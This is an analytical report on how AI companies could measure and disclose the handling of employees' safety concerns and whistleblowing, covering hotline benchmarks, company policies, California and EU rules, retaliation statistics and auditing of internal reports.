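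A high substantiation rate can be a bad sign if employees are so afraid that they report only what they can prove. An AI company should probably want to hear from a researcher who thinks there is a 30% chance that a safety test is flawed, even though most such reports will be wrong. Judgements, such as a warning that a launch is too risky, don't fit the categories "substantiated" and "unsubstantiated".

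The NRC's figures on substantiated allegations avoid the worst conflict of interest because the regulator decides which allegations are substantiated. The tables on NHS guardians don't include the number of concerns that proved correct.

### Closing cases quickly

The median time to close a report in NAVEX's data rose from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025. NAVEX suggests heavier workloads, more complex cases or extra steps to check the output of AI tools as possible reasons. Part of the rise may reflect better record-keeping. In 2024, organisations closed between 25% and 37% of reports on the day they arrived, depending on the category, and in 2025 they closed between 15% and 25%. NAVEX warns that many same-day closures aren't real, because the case has only moved to another department that is still investigating. If organisations stopped marking such cases as closed, the median would rise even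 if no investigation took longer.

Median closure time also leaves out cases that are still open. If a company receives 20 reports, settles ten easy ones in ten days each and leaves ten hard ones untouched, it can truthfully report a median of ten days. The NRC deals with this by listing open cases too. Its *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* shows, for example, that the Palisades plant in Michigan had five allegations still under evaluation in June 2026.

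Even an accurate average may not show whether the company acted in time. If a tester reports a week before a launch that an evaluation was skipped, an answer after 28 days is too late to affect the launch decision.

### Anonymous reports

The share of reports made anonymously may be a poor measure of fear. It was 55% at NAVEX's median organisation and 56% in data from Safecall (2026), another hotline provider, but 12.4% for the NHS guardians.

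Much of the difference may come from the channel employees use. At NAVEX's median organisation, 71% of web reports were anonymous, compared with only 3% of those made through conversations, emails and similar routes. At those rates, a company that received 80% of its reports online and the rest through the other routes would have an anonymous share of about 57%. If it received 40% online, the share would be about 30%, even if employees were just as afraid. A company could therefore lower its anonymous share by making its web form harder to find, but the employees who most needed the form might then not report at all.

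Anonymity makes investigations harder because organisations usually cannot ask the reporter follow-up questions. At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, only 31% of people who reported anonymously returned to the system. Organisations upheld about a third of anonymous reports and half of named ones. The gap could reflect weaker evidence, unanswered follow-up questions or less effort by investigators.

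### No findings of retaliation

Organisations in NAVEX's benchmark data upheld only 16% of retaliation reports, compared with 45% of harassment reports and 32% of discrimination reports. These figures suggest that a company could easily reach the point where it can claim its investigators have never found a case of retaliation.

A company with 5,000 employees that matches the benchmarks would receive about 82 reports a year, and about one of them would allege retaliation. If the company upheld 16% of those allegations, it would find retaliation about once every six years. But if 22% of the people who made the 82 reports were treated badly for it, as in Brown's survey, about 18 employees a year would have suffered for speaking up, even though the company could report zero cases of retaliation in most years.

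Some retaliation reports are surely mistaken, and a fair investigator will reject them. But retaliation is also hard to prove, and an employee who believes they were punished for an internal report has to trust the same company with a second one. NAVEX cautions that few reports of retaliation don't necessarily mean a low risk of it. A company may have none because it treated everyone fairly, or because it convinced employees that complaining again would make things worse.

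## What AI companies disclose and what data would correct the picture

OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies on how employees can raise safety concerns, but neither regularly publishes how many concerns it receives or what happens to them. New rules in California and the European Union will produce some statistics, but only about incidents and about reports that reach the authorities. Companies could supply most of the missing figures from records they already keep.

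### Two published policies

OpenAI first published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In January 2026, it replaced that three-page policy with a thirteen-page one, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not made public, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

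| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns covered | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern about AI safety | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who can use it | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services | Employees, board members and apparently research partners |
| Who receives reports | Managers, the compliance team and several other departments | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
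| Anonymous route | A hotline that the compliance team manages | NAVEX software |

OpenAI's policy sets deadlines for responding to reports of misconduct, but not to safety concerns. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally promises an update within 30 days. After closing some kinds of misconduct case, it may also check whether the employee has suffered retaliation. AIWI welcomed these commitments, but an employee who raises a safety concern is promised only that they will hear when the review is over, with no date. An employee who thinks a required test is too weak may therefore wait much longer for news than one who accuses a colleague of deliberately skipping it.

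The compliance team can pass a safety concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". AIWI found no appeal process in the policy, and no direct route to the committee for an employee who disagrees with the outcome. At Anthropic, the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025 required the officer to update the board regularly on substantial cases of noncompliance and on overall trends. The trends matter because a director who hears only about escalated cases sees a selected sample, much as a newspaper reader does.

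A policy's scope also affects which concerns a company could count. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels for staff: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and the anonymous channel for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A researcher who thinks a release is premature but knows it breaks no rule would presumably use the forum. If Anthropic published only the number of noncompliance reports, that concern would not be counted.

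Less is public about other developers. Before Anthropic published its policy, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, compared eight companies and found that only OpenAI had a public one. Google, Meta and Alibaba promised in their codes of conduct not to retaliate, and xAI described its protections when answering the institute's questionnaire. The institute found no public policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai. According to AIWI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published their policies in January 2026.

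The companies' answers to the questionnaire also differed widely on who receives reports. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company named only its human resources department and outside authorities. Another also listed a board member or committee, its chief compliance or risk officer, its legal department and an independent third party. An employee with a complaint about the chief executive would have better options at the second company.

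Even a detailed policy may give employees little they can enforce. AIWI notes that OpenAI's promises don't clearly bind it beyond what the law already requires. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that most OpenAI staff are employed at will, so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. An employee deciding whether to trust the policy would learn more from what happened to people who used it than from its wording.

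### Policies without results

AIWI's *AI Companies* rates OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral on whether they publish a whistleblowing policy and whether they publish its results. The page is part of a campaign that asks developers to publish these policies. All six companies fail on results. To pass, a company would have to publish evidence such as how many reports it received and resolved, how many people complained of retaliation, and how many reporters later left. AIWI rates only openness, so a company with poor results could score well by publishing them.

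Of the AI companies, Anthropic has come closest to disclosing how much employees use its reporting system. It committed in its policy to check compliance through monitoring and internal and external reviews, and it shared some usage information in a review of its Responsible Scaling Policy with METR. AIWI describes that disclosure as informal and wants Anthropic to make it regular.

OpenAI should also have the underlying data, because its compliance team tracks each concern it receives. AIWI found no mention in OpenAI's policy of performance measures or regular reports to the board, employees or the public, though OpenAI may produce some of these anyway.

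An AI company would not be unusual in publishing statistics about whistleblowing cases. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, of which 54% did so, mostly in their annual reports. An AI developer with a compliance team and case-management software can do the same.

OpenAI has started to publish more about its models' misbehaviour. On 16 September 2026 it released six reports and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose cases where models behave in ways their developers did not intend. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

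Reports like these can help outsiders judge internal channels if the company explains who noticed the problem, whether anyone had warned of it, and what managers did. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, lists employee escalation as one of several ways to detect safety incidents, alongside automated monitoring, user feedback and tips from regulators or the press. A yearly count of incidents by detection method would take little work to produce and would give outsiders some idea of how often employees catch problems that automated monitoring misses.

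### Surveys of AI staff

Surveys could capture concerns that never reach a compliance team, but few surveys of AI employees have public results so far. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies and reports that a large share did not know of their company's whistleblowing system or did not understand it. It also quotes two answers from an anonymous survey. One person felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, and another expected subtle consequences for using them rather than dismissal.

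On the campaign page, AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed or surveyed, or how it found them. "A large share" could mean six people out of ten or sixty out of a hundred. The quotations show that some insiders are afraid, but not how many.

At least one former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. If that is right, low attendance doesn't show that employees have no concerns, since some may have stayed away to avoid attracting attention.

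AIWI has also set up a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The questions cover concerns that employees could raise, what stops them from doing so, which channels they use and how companies evaluate reports. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to rank the companies.

The survey has to protect respondents' identities while keeping out impostors. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. To screen out impostors, AIWI relies on its recruitment methods, questions that only an insider could answer, and checks for inconsistent answers. It also monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, although it promises "no metadata collection" elsewhere on the same page. A nervous employee who reads both statements may decide not to take part.

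Verifying that respondents are genuine would not make them representative. Suppose the six companies had 10,000 eligible employees, 200 answered, and 80 of those had kept a serious concern to themselves. The share of all employees who had done so could be anywhere from 0.8% to 98.8%. The real figure would almost certainly be well inside that range, but no one could tell where from the survey alone.

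Companies can reach many more of their staff, but an in-house survey doesn't necessarily produce good evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined a survey on the use of AI models that Anthropic had cited in a risk report, and found that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions. Employees probably had little to fear from answering questions about software, but they would have more to fear from saying whether their manager punishes dissent, so an outside body should collect those answers.

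Outsiders may need the company's cooperation to do this, and they can't count on getting it. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies, one unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

### What California will count

California's 2025 act requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal process for reporting catastrophic dangers or violations of the act. A large frontier developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has trained, or started to train, a model using a very large amount of computing power. In January 2026, LawAI identified OpenAI as the only company publicly known to qualify, though more have probably qualified since.

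Besides sending the employee monthly updates, the developer must give its officers and directors quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). If an employee accuses an officer or director, the developer does not have to share the report with that person, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Every large developer therefore has to compile, every quarter, much of the information that outsiders lack, but it can keep the summaries to itself.

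AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy mentions neither the monthly updates nor the quarterly summaries, though the company has to provide both. An employee who knows only the policy wouldn't expect a monthly update, and so wouldn't realise that something was wrong if none came.

Starting on 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of reports from covered employees, the people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* describes the summary as anonymised and aggregated. It will cover only reports that reach the state, so it will omit concerns resolved through a company's internal channel. It may also omit reports from people outside the covered group, such as an engineer who reports a breach of the company's framework. Since the figures will be aggregated, readers may not be able to tell whether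 twelve reports came from one company or from six.

California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a separate annual report from 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill says the report will cover critical safety incidents that the state has reviewed. It therefore won't include warnings that prevented an incident. When developers notify the office of an incident, they must give the date, a description, the reason it is critical, and whether it involved internal use of a model. If the office also asked whether an employee had warned of the problem, researchers could study how companies treated those warnings.

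Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging it to expand the proposals before it.

### What Europe will count

The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models, opened a whistleblowing tool in November 2025. People can use it to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act directly to the office, anonymously if they prefer. The tool doesn't count reports that stay inside a company.

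Since 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive requires employers with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel, keep records of the reports, acknowledge each one within seven days and give feedback within three months. These records would be useful to researchers, but employers don't have to publish them. National governments send the Commission annual statistics only on reports to authorities and their outcomes, and only if they hold the figures centrally.

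| Source | What it counts | Does it include reports that stay inside the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly summaries to officers and directors (California) | Reports through the internal process, and the company's responses | Yes, but the company need not publish them |
| Attorney general's annual summary (California) | Covered employees' reports to the state | No |
| Office of Emergency Services' annual report (California) | Critical safety incidents | No |
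| AI Office's tool (EU) | Reports of AI Act breaches sent to the office | No |
| National statistics under the directive (EU) | Reports to authorities and the resulting investigations | No |

European law may also change which cases become public. OpenAI explains in an appendix to its policy that EU law can protect an employee who goes to the press if a company or authority failed to act in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. LawAI notes that California's act doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency. An unresolved concern at a developer's Paris office might therefore be more likely to reach a newspaper than the same concern in San Francisco, even if managers in both places behaved the same way.

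Official counts would be much more informative if companies also published how many concerns employees raise internally. Suppose that in 2027 covered employees at all large developers raised 300 concerns internally, and that 12 of those concerns also reached California's attorney general. That 4% would give researchers an AI-specific estimate of how often employees take a concern further after raising it internally.

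### A minimum dataset

Seven items, published once a year, would fill most of the gaps. AIWI already recommends several of them.

| Item | Gap it closes |
|---|---|
| Concerns raised, by type and severity | The denominator, and whether a good average hides failures on grave concerns |
| Route: manager, hotline, committee or board | Whether a higher count reflects more concerns or a change in where people take them |
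| Time to close, including cases still open | Whether the company responded before it was too late |
| Outcome | The resolution rate |
| Appeals and their results | How often a second reviewer disagrees with the first |
| Reporters' job status after 12 months | Dismissals and departures that nobody reported as retaliation |
| Anonymous staff survey, including people who have left | Concerns that nobody raised, and mistreatment that the company doesn't know about |

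The company should also publish its number of employees, so that readers can turn counts into rates.

The employee and the reviewer should both rate a concern's severity when it is raised, before anyone knows the outcome. If employees rated 30 concerns as severe and reviewers agreed about only five, either employees lack information that would reassure them or reviewers underrate severity. An auditor could read the other 25 to find out which explanation is right.

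Companies could report outcomes more usefully by replacing "substantiated" and "unsubstantiated" with five categories: the company made a change, it kept its decision and explained why, it found the concern mistaken, it had too little information, or the case is still open. An objection to a launch that went ahead could then count as properly handled if the person responsible considered it and replied. Readers who think the company should have stopped the launch could still see how often it overruled such objections.

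A company that publishes the job status of employees who raised concerns should publish the same data for people in similar jobs who didn't. If 15% of its staff leave in an ordinary year, about nine out of 60 people who raised concerns would leave anyway, and chance alone would produce 14 or more departures about 6% of the time. Even a clear difference between the groups wouldn't prove retaliation, because some people resign after losing an argument that their managers handled fairly. Job status also wouldn't show withheld promotions or reassigned projects, and the company can't track people who raised concerns anonymously.

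The staff survey has to cover those cases, and it can use much the same questions as workforce surveys in other fields. It should also go to people who left in the past two years, with a written promise that answering doesn't breach any exit agreement. The organisation that runs the survey should publish the response rate, which readers need to calculate bounds.

These data would also help outsiders interpret the news. If a company reported 20 unresolved concerns and outsiders already knew of six, the visibility rate for its failures would be 30%, a number researchers now have to guess. One company's rate might not apply to another, but estimates from four or five companies would at least show how much the rate varies.

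### No retaliation among 60 reporters

If a company follows up with 60 employees who raised concerns and finds that none suffered retaliation, it might announce that its retaliation rate is zero. That could be true of those 60 people, but an employee thinking of raising a concern wants to know their own risk.

If each person who raises a concern has the same probability p of suffering retaliation, independently of the others, the chance that all 60 escape it is (1 − p)^60.

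| True retaliation rate | Chance of no cases among 60 people |
|---|---|
| 1% | 55% |
| 2% | 30% |
| 5% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

A company with a true rate of 2% would have a clean record among 60 people nearly a third of the time. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the rate that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time, which here is 4.9%. A shortcut called the rule of three divides three by the number of people and gives almost the same answer, since 3/60 is 5%. It works because the chance of a clean record among n people, (1 − p)^n, is close to e^(−np) when the rate p is small, and e^(−3) is about 5%.

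To bring the limit down to 1%, the company would need about 300 people to raise concerns without a single case of retaliation. At ten people a year, that would take 30 years. Small developers therefore can't prove from their own records that retaliation is rare, even if it never happens.

Critics can't conclude much from such a small sample either. If one of the 60 had suffered retaliation, the observed rate would be 1.7%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from less than 0.1% to about 9%.

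The limit of 5% also assumes that the company would have found any retaliation. If its investigators recognise only one case in four, the limit rises to about 20%. If the company could follow up only 40 of the 60 people, the other 20 might all have suffered retaliation, so the rate among the 60 alone could be as high as 33%. The 60 also aren't independent observations if most of them worked for the same few managers. A new head of research could also make the whole record out of date.

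### Small teams and trade secrets

Detailed figures could expose the people who raised the concerns. If a biosecurity team has three members, an entry for one severe biosecurity concern, sent through the hotline and still open, might let a colleague guess who sent it. LawAI thinks that companies can probably identify many anonymous reporters already, especially if they limit the channel to a small group, and that California's act doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. But published figures could also give clues to colleagues who have never seen the report.

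A company can reduce this risk by merging categories, withholding very small numbers and combining several years of data. But if it publishes the total and the number for every category except one, anyone can work out the missing number by subtraction.

Companies could also send their figures to an outside body that publishes only industry totals. This protects individuals better but can hide a company that handles concerns poorly. If four developers each resolved 36 of 40 concerns and a fifth resolved 16 of 40, the pooled rate would be 80%, and the fifth company could quote that figure instead of its own 40%. In a reasonable compromise, each company would publish its total number of concerns, resolution rate and survey response rate, and the outside body would publish the industry-wide breakdown by type, severity and route. Readers still couldn't see how a particular company handled severe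 concerns, so someone independent would have to check those files.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. OpenAI (2026) tells current and former employees that its confidentiality agreements still prohibit revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects. The worry is fair when it concerns the text of a report, since a description of a flawed safety test may reveal how a company trains its models. But it is a weak objection to publishing counts, because a competitor would gain little from knowing, for example, that a company closed 31 safety concerns last year and took a median of 19 days.

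A company can publish a redacted version of a sensitive text and let a reviewer read all of it. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer who has read both versions can tell the public whether the redactions hide anything that matters. Anthropic also plans to publish its regular risk reports with some redactions and aims to have independent outsiders review them. According to PolicyRisk, when developers redact documents they publish under state law, California already requires them to explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years. The same rule would suit summaries of employees' concerns.

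### Checking the company's figures

Once a company publishes its figures, managers have a reason to make them look better without handling concerns better. A manager could relabel a severe safety concern as a product disagreement, or persuade the employee to settle it in conversation so it never enters the register. OpenAI's compliance team may find, often correctly, that the right people are already dealing with a concern. But if a company left all such cases out of its safety figures, it would omit many of the most serious disputes.

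An auditor who reads closed files at random makes mislabelling riskier for the company. If the company closed 200 concerns last year and mislabelled ten, an auditor who read 30 files would have an 81% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If it had mislabelled only three, the chance would be 39%. The auditor should therefore read every file that either the employee or the reviewer rated as severe, and sample the rest. Reading 30 files would take one person six weeks, even at a full day per file.

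The staff survey can reveal concerns that nobody wrote down. If 150 people said they had raised a concern with their manager and the register contained only 20 reported by managers, the auditor would know that most of these concerns were missing. That might be harmless, because many would be minor problems that took five minutes to fix. To check, the auditor could ask a sample of managers what they had done with the concerns they received.

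The harder problem is that the company decides whether its own critics are right. At Anthropic, a report of noncompliance normally goes to the executive in charge of the policy that the company may have broken. That executive will understand the policy better than most people, but will also have a stronger motive than most to believe that the company is following it. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's October firings exposed the dangers of relying on companies' own judgement, though the conflict of interest exists whichever side was right about the firings.

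Outside auditors can have conflicts of interest too. Enron, for example, paid its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen. An auditor may be lenient with an AI company that chose it and can replace it next year. A regulator could instead assign auditors and rotate them every few years, although few people without ties to the industry can judge a dispute about a model's safety tests.

An auditor could check whether someone with the right expertise read the concern, whether the person who approved the launch saw it beforehand, whether the employee received an answer, and whether the company made the changes it promised. These checks don't require deciding whether the launch was too dangerous, so auditors with opposite views about AI risk should usually be able to agree on the results.
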